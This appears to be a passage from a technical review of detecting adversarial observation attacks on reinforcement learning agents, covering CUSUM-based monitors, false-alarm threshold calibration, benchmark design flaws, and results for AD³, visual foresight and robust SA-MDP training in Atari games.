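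Bayraktar and Lai studied a similar problem with $N$ sensors that all observe the same change, one of which may be compromised. If none is, a control centre can add up all their evidence in one CUSUM, and the delay is about $\ln\gamma/(ND)$, where $D$ is the divergence for one sensor. But a compromised sensor can keep pushing the sum up by sending readings that look as if the change has already happened. To keep the run length before a false alarm at $\gamma$, the centre must then raise the threshold in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of $\ln\gamma$, and the delay also grows in proportion to $\gamma$.

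Their remedy is for each sensor to run its own CUSUM and for the centre to ignore the first alarm and act on the second, since a single dishonest sensor can cause only one alarm. The delay is then at most about $2\ln\gamma/D$, whatever the dishonest sensor does. This bound is about $2N$ times the delay when all sensors are honest and share one sum, but it still grows only with the logarithm of the run length. If up to $m$ sensors may be dishonest, the centre can wait for $m+1$ alarms, as long as $m$ is less than half of $N$.

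The analysis assumes that the sensors' readings are independent. Teammates in a game often see much the same scene, so a second alarm from a teammate would be weaker confirmation than one from an independent sensor.

### Evidence from monitoring observations

DEXTER+C, the CUSUM version of Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, monitors an agent's observations, not its actions. It therefore provides little evidence about how well attacks show up in behaviour, but it is a useful test of accumulation. At each step, the detector extracts statistical features from the last ten observations and computes an anomaly score. CUSUM then adds up the amount by which each score exceeds the clean average, with no slack term.

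Nasvytis and colleagues compared it with PEDM, the leading detector at the time. PEDM predicts the environment's next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. They gave PEDM a CUSUM too, so differences between the two detectors come mainly from the scores. They counted a missed anomaly as a delay of the whole episode, about 200 steps.

In one set of tests, the observations were noisy throughout the episode, and the anomaly was a change from independent noise to noise in which each value depends on earlier ones. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DEXTER+C detected the change after 13 to 23 steps on average, depending on the noise, while PEDM with CUSUM took 79 to 199. Adding up evidence did not help PEDM because its score hardly responds to this kind of change. Its AUC for single steps was between 0.51 and 0.62, close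 to guessing.

Other tests used more familiar disturbances, such as a change in the body's mass or an extra force. For minor disturbances, DEXTER's score for a single step had an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.76. A monitor that relied on a single score would either raise constant false alarms or miss most of the anomalies. Using the same scores, CUSUM raised an alarm after 42 to 54 steps on average, with a target false alarm rate of 1% per episode. These results are the paper's best support for adding up weak evidence.

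The order reversed for severe disturbances in Cartpole. PEDM with CUSUM detected all five kinds within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C took 50 to 69 steps for four of them and missed the fifth, a strong external force. DEXTER+C was slow because its features need several steps of data and respond poorly to severe disturbances. Its AUC was lower for the severe version than for the minor one in nine out of ten cases. Accumulation did not cause the delay, since PEDM also used a CUSUM, and the sum passes the threshold immediately when one observation provides overwhelming evidence.

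In Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, PEDM with CUSUM was faster on only one of the five severe disturbances. It took more than 190 steps on the other four, even though its single-step AUC was at least 0.95 on three of them. A score that separates clean and anomalous steps this well should accumulate evidence quickly, so the threshold was probably too high, perhaps because a few clean episodes contained large prediction errors.

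Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. Similarly, an action monitor could keep one sum for scores that respond to a single strange action and another for scores that describe a longer pattern. Each sum would need a higher threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

### A case where the theory applies

*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) analyses a problem in which the assumptions behind CUSUM hold much better. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends one action to each player. No player can gain by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. The mediator could be, for example, a map server that spreads drivers over several routes.

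At an unknown time, the attacker takes control of the recommendations and draws them from a different distribution to harm one player. That player sees only its own payoff in each round and has to decide when to stop trusting the mediator. Rounds are independent, and the attacker's distribution stays the same once the attack begins. The player knows the clean distribution but not the attacker's.

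Kazari and colleagues treat this as a game between the attacker and the victim. The victim's total loss before the alarm is roughly the loss per round multiplied by the delay. An attacker who changes the recommendations more does more harm per round, but also increases the divergence and so shortens the delay. The researchers derive a family of attack distributions that best balance harm per round against delay for the attacker, and show that a generalised form of CUSUM is asymptotically optimal against them. In simulations on a standard traffic problem based on the Sioux Falls road network, the detector effectively limited the victim's losses.

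A reinforcement learning agent is harder to analyse than the drivers in the traffic problem, because its actions affect the states that follow, while the drivers' actions don't change the next round. Kazari and colleagues note that no analytical framework exists for the general problem with several learning agents, and describe their result as a possible first step towards one.

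## Setting and checking the alarm threshold

The run-length formulas for CUSUM seldom hold exactly for an agent playing a game, so a defender usually sets the threshold by experiment, running the monitor on recorded clean episodes and choosing a threshold that the clean scores rarely pass. For published detectors, "rarely" can refer to steps, episodes or long runs of episodes, and the same percentage means something very different in each case.

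### From clean scores to a threshold

After building AD³'s clean table from twelve episodes, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues ran 24 more, pooled the scores from those 24, and set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the pool. At the 95th percentile, 5% of the pooled scores lie above the threshold, so the procedure controls a rate per step, not per episode. For five of their nine agents, including all three Pong agents, they used the 100th percentile, which is the highest score in any of the 24 episodes. This choice also limits how often a clean episode has any score above the threshold.

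They tried combinations of the percentile, the warm-up and the other settings, and kept the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Measuring recall requires attacked episodes, so the threshold did not depend on clean episodes alone. A defender could do the same by attacking their own agent, but the settings would then suit the attacks the defender thought of.

For DEXTER+C, Nasvytis and colleagues set a false alarm rate per episode. They split their held-out clean data in half and use one half to compute the average clean score, which the CUSUM subtracts at every step. They then run the CUSUM through each episode in the other half and record its highest value. For a target rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of these highest values. An episode causes an alarm exactly when its highest value passes the threshold, so about 1% of clean episodes should cause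 one, however strongly the scores cluster within an episode.

The published pseudocode would raise this rate because it resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative during deployment, but not during calibration. Suppose three scores differ from the average by −3, −3 and +4. Without the reset, the sum goes to −3, −6 and −2 and never rises above its starting value of zero. With the reset, it reaches 4. The calibration therefore underestimates how high the deployed sum will climb. If the scores were independent and the episodes long, a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of clean episodes would give them in about 2%. The released code may not have this problem, but anyone who rebuilds the detector from the paper should add the reset to the calibration step.

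*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) controls the false alarm rate over a run of many episodes. The monitor tracks an agent's rewards, not its actions, but Greenberg and Mannor point out that the method works for any episodic signal. Several times per episode, the monitor tests whether recent rewards are lower than in clean data. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal has to run fast, it does this at 40 points per episode and tests two lengths of history at each point, so a run of 50 episodes contains 4,000 tests.

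Even if each test has only a small chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over the whole run can be large. The standard safe method for limiting it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a run of 4,000 tests, each test would get a rate of 1 in 80,000. This would be far too strict, because neighbouring tests use almost the same data and tend to raise false alarms together.

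Greenberg and Mannor instead use a bootstrap, which simulates new data by drawing repeatedly from recorded data. They draw whole clean episodes at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial run. They carry out every test on this run and record the most extreme result. After repeating this many times, they choose the threshold that the most extreme result passes in only 5% of the artificial runs.

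They draw whole episodes because the steps within one depend on each other. In HalfCheetah, rewards stay correlated for hundreds of steps. Drawing single steps would remove these correlations from the artificial runs, so unusual rewards would be scattered instead of clustered. The threshold would then usually be too low for a monitor that accumulates evidence. Different episodes, however, are close to independent if each one starts afresh.

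In tests on three simulated control tasks, the measured false alarm rates were close to the 5% target. Each rate was measured over 100 runs, so it is a fairly rough estimate. Five false alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

| Procedure | What the target limits | Target used |
|---|---|---|
| AD³ | share of clean scores above the threshold | 0% to 10%, depending on the agent |
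| DEXTER+C | share of clean episodes with an alarm | 1% |
| Greenberg and Mannor | share of runs of 30 or 50 clean episodes with an alarm | 5% |

The 5% target in the last row is the strictest for a defender who runs many episodes. A false alarm rate of 1% per episode gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 episodes. To bring that chance down to 5%, the rate per episode has to be about 0.1%.

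### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a defender sets the threshold at the highest score in 24 clean episodes, as AD³ does for Pong. If the next clean episode is comparable to those 24, each of the 25 is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new episode has at most a 1/25 (4%) chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds however the scores are distributed and however the steps depend on each other. AD³'s false alarm rate should be lower still, because one high score is not enough to trigger an alarm.

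However, the 4% is an average over all the sets of 24 episodes that the defender might have recorded, and a particular set may contain only quiet episodes. The true rate exceeds 5% whenever all 24 fall in the quietest 95%, which has a probability of $0.95^{24}$, or 29%. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%, the defender would need 299 clean episodes, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

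The bootstrap cannot make up for a shortage of episodes. For example, a defender might use a monitor that starts afresh in every episode and want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 50 episodes. With only 24 recorded episodes, 88% of the artificial runs include the highest-scoring episode, so the bootstrap sets the threshold at that score and no artificial run exceeds it. But the highest score among 74 comparable episodes has a 50/74 chance of falling in one of the 50 new ones, so the real chance of a false alarm is 68%. A threshold at the highest recorded score would meet the 5% target only with at least 950 clean episodes. Greenberg and Mannor recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 for each task, although they found that 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

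Checking a threshold takes data too, and these must be new episodes that played no part in setting it. If the true false alarm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For ten episodes, this falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26 .$$

A detector that raises no false alarms in ten clean episodes could still have a false alarm rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The tests of AD³ used ten episodes per setting, so even perfect precision in them is weak evidence of how often the detector would interrupt a clean game in long use. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ clean episodes without a false alarm is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 such episodes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

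### What an alarm is worth

A defender may need a low false alarm rate because attacks are probably rare. If one episode in 1,000 is under attack, a monitor that catches every attack but has a false alarm rate of 1% per episode raises about ten false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be useful if it starts a more demanding check instead of stopping the agent. If a second monitor also caught every attack, had a 1% false alarm rate, and made errors independently of the first, then 91% of the alarms raised by both would be right. Two monitors of the same actions would not be independent, because an unusual game with no attack could mislead both, but a monitor that used a second camera would come closer to independence.

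How strict the threshold should be depends on what the errors cost. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an episode is under attack, $F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $S$ the cost of each attacked step before the alarm. If $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate per episode, the expected cost of an episode is

$$(1-\pi)\,F\,\alpha+\pi\,S\times\text{delay}.$$

For CUSUM, the delay grows by about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ as the defender lowers $\alpha$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the attacked pattern from the clean one. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives the best rate:

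$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{\pi\,S}{(1-\pi)\,F\,D}.$$

This example uses the two-action agent, which switches actions on 10% of clean steps and 40% of attacked ones, and the CUSUM monitor that adds 3 for a switch and subtracts 1 for a repeat. Episodes last 500 steps, and one in 1,000 is under attack from the start. A false alarm costs £10 because someone has to check the game, and each attacked step before the alarm costs £100. The table gives approximate costs per 1,000 episodes.

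| Threshold | False alarm rate per episode | Average delay (steps) | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28% | 16 | £2,830 | £1,600 | £4,430 |
| 14 | 6.9% | 21 | £690 | £2,100 | £2,790 |
| 17 | 1.5% | 26 | £150 | £2,600 | £2,750 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 31 | £30 | £3,100 | £3,130 |

The formula gives a best rate of 3.2%, which lies between the rates in the two cheapest rows. If an attacked step cost only £10, the threshold of 20 would be the cheapest of the four. The totals for thresholds 14 and 17 are almost equal, so the defender can choose a good threshold without precise cost estimates, though getting the order of magnitude wrong does matter.

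The AUC is a poor guide to this choice because it averages over every false alarm rate. In the example, most of the ROC curve covers thresholds that no defender would use. Recall at a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1% is more informative, if there are enough clean episodes to measure it.

### When the clean data go out of date

All these calculations assume that new clean episodes are comparable to the recorded ones. This assumption fails when the operator retrains the agent or the agent's surroundings change.

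Suppose the operator retrains the two-action agent, and the new policy, which may be just as good, switches on 15% of clean steps instead of 10%. With the threshold still at 17, an exact step-by-step calculation gives an average run length to false alarm of about 1,950 steps instead of 32,000, and false alarms occur in about 23% of clean episodes instead of 1.5%. Retraining can also hide attacks if the new policy switches less often. If it switches on only 5% of clean steps and an attack quadruples that to 20%, the sum still tends to fall, because 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 is negative.

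Longer episodes can cause false alarms even if the agent's behaviour at each step stays the same. DEXTER+C subtracts the average clean score but no slack, so its sum rises by chance in clean play and typically gets higher the longer the episode lasts. If the scores were independent, doubling the episode length would raise a threshold's false alarm rate from 1% to about 9%.

A change in the environment is harder to deal with than retraining because it may happen unannounced. Greenberg and Mannor designed their test to detect such changes, including stronger gravity and a heavier body. An action monitor's score may not be enough to distinguish these changes from an attack. The operator has to find the cause before recording new clean data, or an attack could become part of the clean record. Updating the clean table automatically during deployment carries the same risk.

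After a confirmed harmless change, the defender has to record new clean episodes and set the threshold again. Computing the threshold with Greenberg and Mannor's bootstrap took about half an hour per task and test, but collecting several hundred trusted episodes could take much longer on a physical robot.

### Measuring a monitor fairly

Two studies from 2026 show how much the design of a test can affect the results. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon landing. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) covers fifteen detectors and six tasks. The faults include noisy sensors and stuck motors but no adversarial perturbations, and most of the detectors use the agent's observations. The results therefore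 can't be used to estimate how well an action monitor would catch an attack, but the measurement problems are the same.

One of these problems is that scores can change over an episode even if nothing goes wrong. Many tests compare the scores after a fault with those from earlier in the same episode, so any detector whose score naturally rises gets a better result. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two thirds of each clean landing as faulty. A detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge had an AUC of 0.81 on these false labels.

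Their solution is to compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a clean episode that has the same random seed. This lowered the same detector's average AUC across the nine faults from 0.90 to 0.54, close to guessing. In the November study, eight of the fifteen detectors separated the early and late parts of clean episodes. AD³'s clean score starts high and falls, so comparing it with earlier steps would cause the opposite error, making a late attack look less unusual than it is.

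A detector can use the same idea. Mittag and colleagues estimated the clean average and standard deviation of their score separately for each step, then used them to measure how far each new score was from normal for that step. Compared with using a single average for the whole episode, this raised the AUC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by about 16 steps. With a separate threshold for each step, AD³ might be able to raise alarms during its current warm-up, but only for attacks strong enough to stand out from the early noise.

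The attack should also start at a random time. Nasvytis and colleagues drew the start at random from almost the whole episode. Both 2026 studies fixed it at one third of the maximum length, which is step 166 in the landing task. A detector that ignored the agent and always raised an alarm at step 170 would have an average delay of four steps. Researchers also can't measure how the delay depends on the length of the clean period with a fixed start, and this dependence is the main weakness of scores that use the whole episode.

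Detection delays are comparable only if the detectors have the same false alarm rate. In the July benchmark, PEDM, which predicts the next state, had the highest average AUC at 0.874, but it took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. A detector based on simple statistics of recent observations had an AUC of 0.839 and took only 49 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's delay to its threshold, which was the highest score in held-out clean data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Part of the difference in delay therefore comes from PEDM's stricter threshold, and the benchmark doesn't show which detector would be faster at equal false alarm rates.

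In the November study, most thresholds were set at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 5% of clean steps exceeded them. The fastest detectors took 11 to 13 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with about 19 for a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random. This comparison is rough because real scores cluster, which makes chance crossings further apart. But a defender who allowed false alarms in only 1% of episodes would have to expect longer delays.

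The same study set the thresholds for DEXTER and DEXTER+C differently, which makes their detection times hard to compare. Detection took 46 steps on average with DEXTER and 132 with DEXTER+C, which seems to contradict Nasvytis and colleagues' finding that CUSUM speeds up detection. DEXTER's threshold was the 95th percentile of all clean scores, while DEXTER+C's was the 95th percentile of the clean episodes' highest scores. About the same share of clean steps exceeded the threshold, 4.9% for DEXTER and 4.2% for DEXTER+C, but DEXTER+C's probably came from far fewer episodes, because a sum that has climbed high tends to stay high. A fair comparison would set both thresholds so that the same number of clean episodes raise an alarm.

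An alarm before the attack should count as a false alarm, because in deployment it would have stopped the episode or led the operator to ignore the monitor. The July benchmark ignores earlier alarms and measures the delay from the start of the fault to the next score above the threshold. A detector that is already above its threshold when the fault begins therefore gets a delay of almost zero.

Both 2026 studies, like Nasvytis and colleagues, count a miss as a delay lasting until the end of the episode. This is fairer than leaving misses out of the average, but it mixes late detections with missed ones. An average of 167 steps out of 334 could mean that the detector caught every attack halfway through, or that it caught half of them immediately and missed the rest. For a fault that affected the lander only when it fired its main engine, PEDM's average delay was the full 334 steps, so it missed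 the fault in all twenty episodes. The average also depends on the length of the episode, because each miss counts for more in a longer one. Reporting the share of attacks caught within, say, 10, 50 and 200 steps would be clearer.

Researchers can also unintentionally favour a detector by choosing attack strengths at which it does well. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues set the strength of each fault before running any detector, based only on how much the fault changed the agent's trajectory. Of 54 combinations of task and fault, 39 passed their checks. Only four faults passed in all six tasks, and the main comparison uses those four. They also trained ten agents per task and treated each agent, not each episode, as one independent observation. Episodes from a single agent reflect the same learned policy, so counting them as independent makes the results look more certain than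 they are.

These precautions greatly reduced the apparent benefit of giving the detector the agent's actions as well as its states. In a pilot with one agent and comparisons within episodes, adding the actions seemed to raise the AUC by 0.09. With ten agents per task and comparisons at the same step, the gain was 0.010, though it was consistent. Alarms also came about six steps sooner.

Comparing forward and backward predictions, the idea in the November study's title, brought no measurable benefit. The proposed detector has one network that predicts the next state and another that predicts the previous one. Mittag and colleagues hoped that comparing the two would cancel out the difficulty of predicting some situations. The detector had the highest average AUC of the fifteen tested, at 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. But a version with only the forward network did just as well, with a difference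 in AUC of −0.002 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.001), and raised its alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Had they not tested it, they would probably have credited the backward network with gains that came from smoothing the scores, calibrating them at each step and using the actions.

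## Results against perturbations applied throughout the episode

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ on nine agents, one for each combination of three Atari games and three training algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). A DQN (deep Q-network) agent learns a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value, while A2C and PPO train the policy directly. Tekgul and Marchal attacked each agent in five ways with ε = 0.01 and played ten episodes for each of the 45 combinations of agent and attack.

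| Attack | How the attacker computes the pattern | How long the pattern stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | from the network's gradient at the current state | one step |
| OSFW | from the average gradient over the first states of the episode | the rest of that episode |
| OSFW(U) | from the average gradient over states in an earlier recorded episode | every episode |
| UAP-S | by a search over a recorded episode, with a separate pattern for each of the four frames | every episode |
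| UAP-O | by the same search, with one pattern for all four frames | every episode |

Only the last three attacks are universal. The algorithm for UAP-S and UAP-O goes through the recorded states one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change the agent's action in a state, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it, and clips the result to the bound ε. This produces fainter patterns than the gradient methods, which push most pixels to the bound.

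### Precision and recall

Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Agent | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
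| Breakout, DQN | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 |
| Breakout, A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Breakout, PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 |

AD³ was perfect in 32 of the 45 combinations, including all fifteen in Pong. The paper's abstract says it detects all known adversarial perturbations against reinforcement learning agents, which overstates the results. In their conference slides, Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that AD³ is not effective for two of the three Breakout agents because of its false alarms, and that it is less effective in Freeway when the attack is weak.

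Pong suits this kind of detector because its games last long enough for a 400-step warm-up and clean play hardly varies. The DQN agent, for example, won all ten of its clean games 21 to 0.

### Missed attacks

Tekgul and Marchal attribute the low recall to low action change rates. In some episodes of OSFW(U) against the PPO agent in Freeway, for example, the rate was 20% to 30%, and the agent's average return stayed high. They set the threshold for this agent at the 90th percentile of clean scores, the lowest percentile used for any agent, but AD³ still missed four or five attacks out of ten.

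A low action change rate does not by itself make an attack hard to detect, though. Take the two-action agent that switches on 10% of clean steps, and suppose an attack reverses a quarter of its moves without affecting what it does later. If the reversals are scattered at random, the attack reverses exactly one of two consecutive actions with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The agent then appears to switch on

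$$0.1\times0.625+0.9\times0.375=0.4$$

of steps, which gives a score of 0.311. Now suppose that the reversals come in blocks of 20 steps, with 60 normal steps between blocks. Only two pairs in every 80 contain one reversed and one normal action, so the switching rate is 12% and the score is 0.002. The action change rate is 25% in both cases, but one score is about 150 times the other.

The changed actions seem likely to come in blocks in a game like Freeway, where the best action is often the same for many steps in a row. If they do, the detector missed these attacks partly because of how the changed actions were arranged, which the action change rate doesn't measure.

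AD³ missed harmful attacks in three of the four combinations of agent and game where it missed any. In the fourth, the PPO agent in Freeway, the missed attacks may have done little harm. Tekgul and Marchal report that at ε = 0.01 all the attacks completely destroyed the performance of every other agent. For example, FGSM reduced the Freeway DQN agent's return from 34 to 0 in all ten games of their main attack test, yet AD³ missed two out of ten FGSM attacks on the same agent.

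One possible explanation is that the agent got stuck. An agent that stands at the kerb for a whole game earns no points, but "stay" followed by "stay" is a normal pair if the agent also waits for long stretches in clean play. In the two-action example, an agent that never switches has an anomaly score of only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, and the score would be 0.02 if the clean agent repeated the action 98% of the time. Publishing the return and action change rate of each missed game would show whether this happened.

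### False alarms in Breakout

Because attacked Breakout games can end so soon, AD³ has to classify an episode before its score has settled, which can lead it to stop clean games by mistake. If each combination also included ten clean games, which the paper does not specify, a precision of 0.7 with full recall would mean that AD³ stopped four or five of them, and a precision of 0.8 would mean two or three.

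For the PPO agent, precision is 1.0 for FGSM and 0.8 for the other four attacks, with the same recall. False alarms come from clean games, so they should not depend on the attack when the settings are fixed. The simplest explanation is that Tekgul and Marchal played new clean games for each attack and the difference is due to chance. If so, pooling the results gives a false alarm rate per episode of about a fifth for the PPO agent and about a half for the DQN agent.

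The worst result, 0.2/0.2 for OSFW(U) against the DQN agent, probably means that AD³ was doing no better than guessing. It implies alarms in two of ten attacked games and in at least seven of ten clean ones. If the attack left the score roughly as it was in clean play, AD³ would raise alarms in about half the games in each group. The chance of two or fewer alarms in ten games would then be about 5%, and the chance of seven or more about 17%. Both happening together is unlikely, but less surprising in the worst of 45 results.

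The A2C agent had no false alarms. Its threshold was the highest score in the clean games, while the thresholds for the other two Breakout agents were at the 97th percentile. Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings by F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$. A precision of 0.7 with full recall gives an F1 of 0.82, as does catching 70% of attacks with no false alarms. Going by the four attacks that AD³ always caught, no setting in the search seems to have given an F1 above 0.82 for the DQN agent.

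F1 was a questionable target for this purpose, because attacks are probably rare in real use and no operator would accept a detector that stops half of the clean games.

### How far the evidence goes

Tekgul and Marchal list the best settings for each agent with the precision and recall that AD³ achieved using them, but do not say whether they searched for settings and tested them on separate episodes. Choosing the best of many settings on the test episodes exaggerates performance, because some settings score well by chance. For example, a detector with a true false alarm rate of 10% has a 35% chance of raising no false alarms in ten clean games. If a defender tried twenty such detectors, each on its own ten games, at least one would almost certainly raise none. A grid search exaggerates less than this, because settings tested on the same games tend to succeed and fail together.

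The Pong results are the least open to this doubt, because AD³ worked with the same settings for all three agents. It caught the attack in all 150 attacked games. If those games are representative, the miss rate is below about 2% at 95% confidence. The false alarm rate is much less certain, because ten clean games without an alarm are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The Freeway and Breakout results are weaker evidence because the settings differed between agents.

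Even if the episodes were separate, the same five attacks would have been used both to choose AD³'s settings and to test it. The test therefore doesn't show how AD³ would do against an attack that wasn't used to choose its settings. Tekgul and Marchal give no figures for the delay, and they did not test AD³ on robots with continuous actions.

No independent replication of AD³ appears to have been published. Wu and colleagues include it as a detection method in their survey of work from 2021 to 2025 and repeat its known weaknesses, such as false alarms in short tasks, but add no new measurements. They also note that the field has no common standard for evaluating defences.

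### Visual foresight and robust training under the same attacks

Tekgul and Marchal also tested two existing defences against these attacks on the DQN agents for Pong and Freeway. They reimplemented visual foresight, the method based on predicted frames, and set its threshold low, at 0.01, to get the best detection and recovery.

The other defence changes the agent's training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) treats the task as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a decision problem in which an adversary may alter each observation within a bound. Training includes a penalty for how much such an alteration could change the agent's action. The paper also calculates an upper limit on the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities with and without the perturbation. If that limit is low enough, an attack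 within the bound can do little harm, and it also causes little change in the agent's actions for a monitor to detect.

The table gives the average return in Pong over ten games, then the share of games lost. AD³ has no return of its own because it doesn't alter the agent's play.

| ε | Defence | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | −21.0 / 1.0 | −20.0 / 1.0 | −21.0 / 1.0 | −21.0 / 1.0 | −19.8 / 1.0 |
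| 0.01 | Visual foresight | 21.0 / 0 | −19.7 / 1.0 | −21.0 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| 0.01 | SA-MDP | 21.0 / 0 | 21.0 / 0 | 21.0 / 0 | 21.0 / 0 | 21.0 / 0 |
| 0.01 | AD³ | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 0.02 | None | −19.9 / 1.0 | −21.0 / 1.0 | −21.0 / 1.0 | −20.8 / 1.0 | −20.0 / 1.0 |
| 0.02 | Visual foresight | 21.0 / 0 | −19.7 / 1.0 | −20.5 / 1.0 | 9.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 0.3 |
| 0.02 | SA-MDP | −14.6 / 0.9 | −20.5 / 1.0 | −21.0 / 1.0 | −20.6 / 1.0 | −20.6 / 1.0 |
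| 0.02 | AD³ | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |

AD³ appears to do best because Tekgul and Marchal count a game as not lost if AD³ raises an alarm before the game ends. Its zeros therefore mean that it detected every attack in time to stop the game. They don't mean that the agent played any better, and it may have been losing badly when the alarm was raised. A detector that raised an alarm in every game, attacked or clean, would also have a losing rate of zero. By contrast, the robust agent's zeros at ε = 0.01 come from games it won 21 to 0 under attack.

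Visual foresight restored play completely against FGSM but not at all against OSFW and OSFW(U). Against UAP-S and UAP-O, it brought the score to roughly even. OSFW and OSFW(U) probably did the most damage because their fixed, gradient-based patterns are stronger than the UAP patterns and remain in three of the agent's four frames. FGSM computes its perturbation for one particular set of four frames, so replacing a single frame may be enough to make it ineffective. Visual foresight also did better against UAP-S at ε = 0.02 than at 0.01, perhaps because a larger perturbation is easier to detect.

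One average return in the table is inconsistent with its losing rate. Ten completed wins in Pong cannot average 0.7, because the smallest winning margin is one point. Either the returns and the losing rates come from different games, or some games were cut short before either side reached 21.

The robust agent won every game at ε = 0.01 and lost nearly every game at 0.02. Tekgul and Marchal used published agents trained for a bound of only 1/255, or about 0.004, so these perturbations were about two and a half and five times as large as the agents were trained for. An agent trained for a larger bound might have withstood larger perturbations, but it might also have played somewhat worse without them. The published agents take a single frame as input, not four, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack on them.

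In Freeway, the robust agent was much harder to defeat. It scored 30 against every attack at ε = 0.01, at least 29.4 at 0.02, and about 21 at 0.05, while the undefended agent never averaged more than 4. Visual foresight kept the return between 20.9 and 32.6 at 0.01, but at 0.05 the return fell to 1 against OSFW and 0 against OSFW(U). Both defences lowered the score in clean games, from 34 for the undefended agent to 32 with visual foresight and 30 for the robust agent.

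In slides for another talk, Tekgul and Marchal call visual foresight ineffective against universal perturbations and SA-MDP ineffective against larger ones. In Pong, the claim about visual foresight is true for OSFW(U) but too harsh for UAP-S and UAP-O, where visual foresight reduced the agent's losses from every game to at most three in ten.

### What can follow an alarm

Suspending the game avoids a loss in Pong but makes less sense in Freeway, where the agent can only gain points and stopping forfeits any it would still have scored. Stopping a robot in mid-stride or a car in traffic may itself be dangerous. Suspension also achieves the goal of any attacker who only wants the agent to stop working.

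A fallback controller can take over after the alarm. Wu and colleagues describe a related safety shield. It learns about unsafe behaviour from an adversary trained to cause it, and intervenes when the estimated danger passes a threshold. They give no figures for how well it works.

The Freeway results allow a rough estimate for a different fallback, in which the ordinary agent plays until AD³ raises an alarm and the robust agent plays from then on. If the alarm comes a quarter of the way through an attacked game and the ordinary agent has scored almost nothing by then, the robust agent would add about 22 points, three quarters of the 30 it would score by playing the whole game. But the ordinary agent scores four points more than the robust agent in every clean game, so switching is the better policy unless more than about a third of games are under attack. This estimate ignores missed attacks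 and false alarms, and it assumes that the robust agent can withstand the attack, whereas in Pong at ε = 0.02 it would have lost too.

Another option is to clean the observations and keep using the same agent. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, trained one network to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If any part of its output differs from the actual observation by more than a threshold, a second network, the denoiser, estimates the clean observation, and the agent acts on that estimate. They trained the denoiser by perturbing recorded clean observations, so no robot had to risk a fall by moving under attack.

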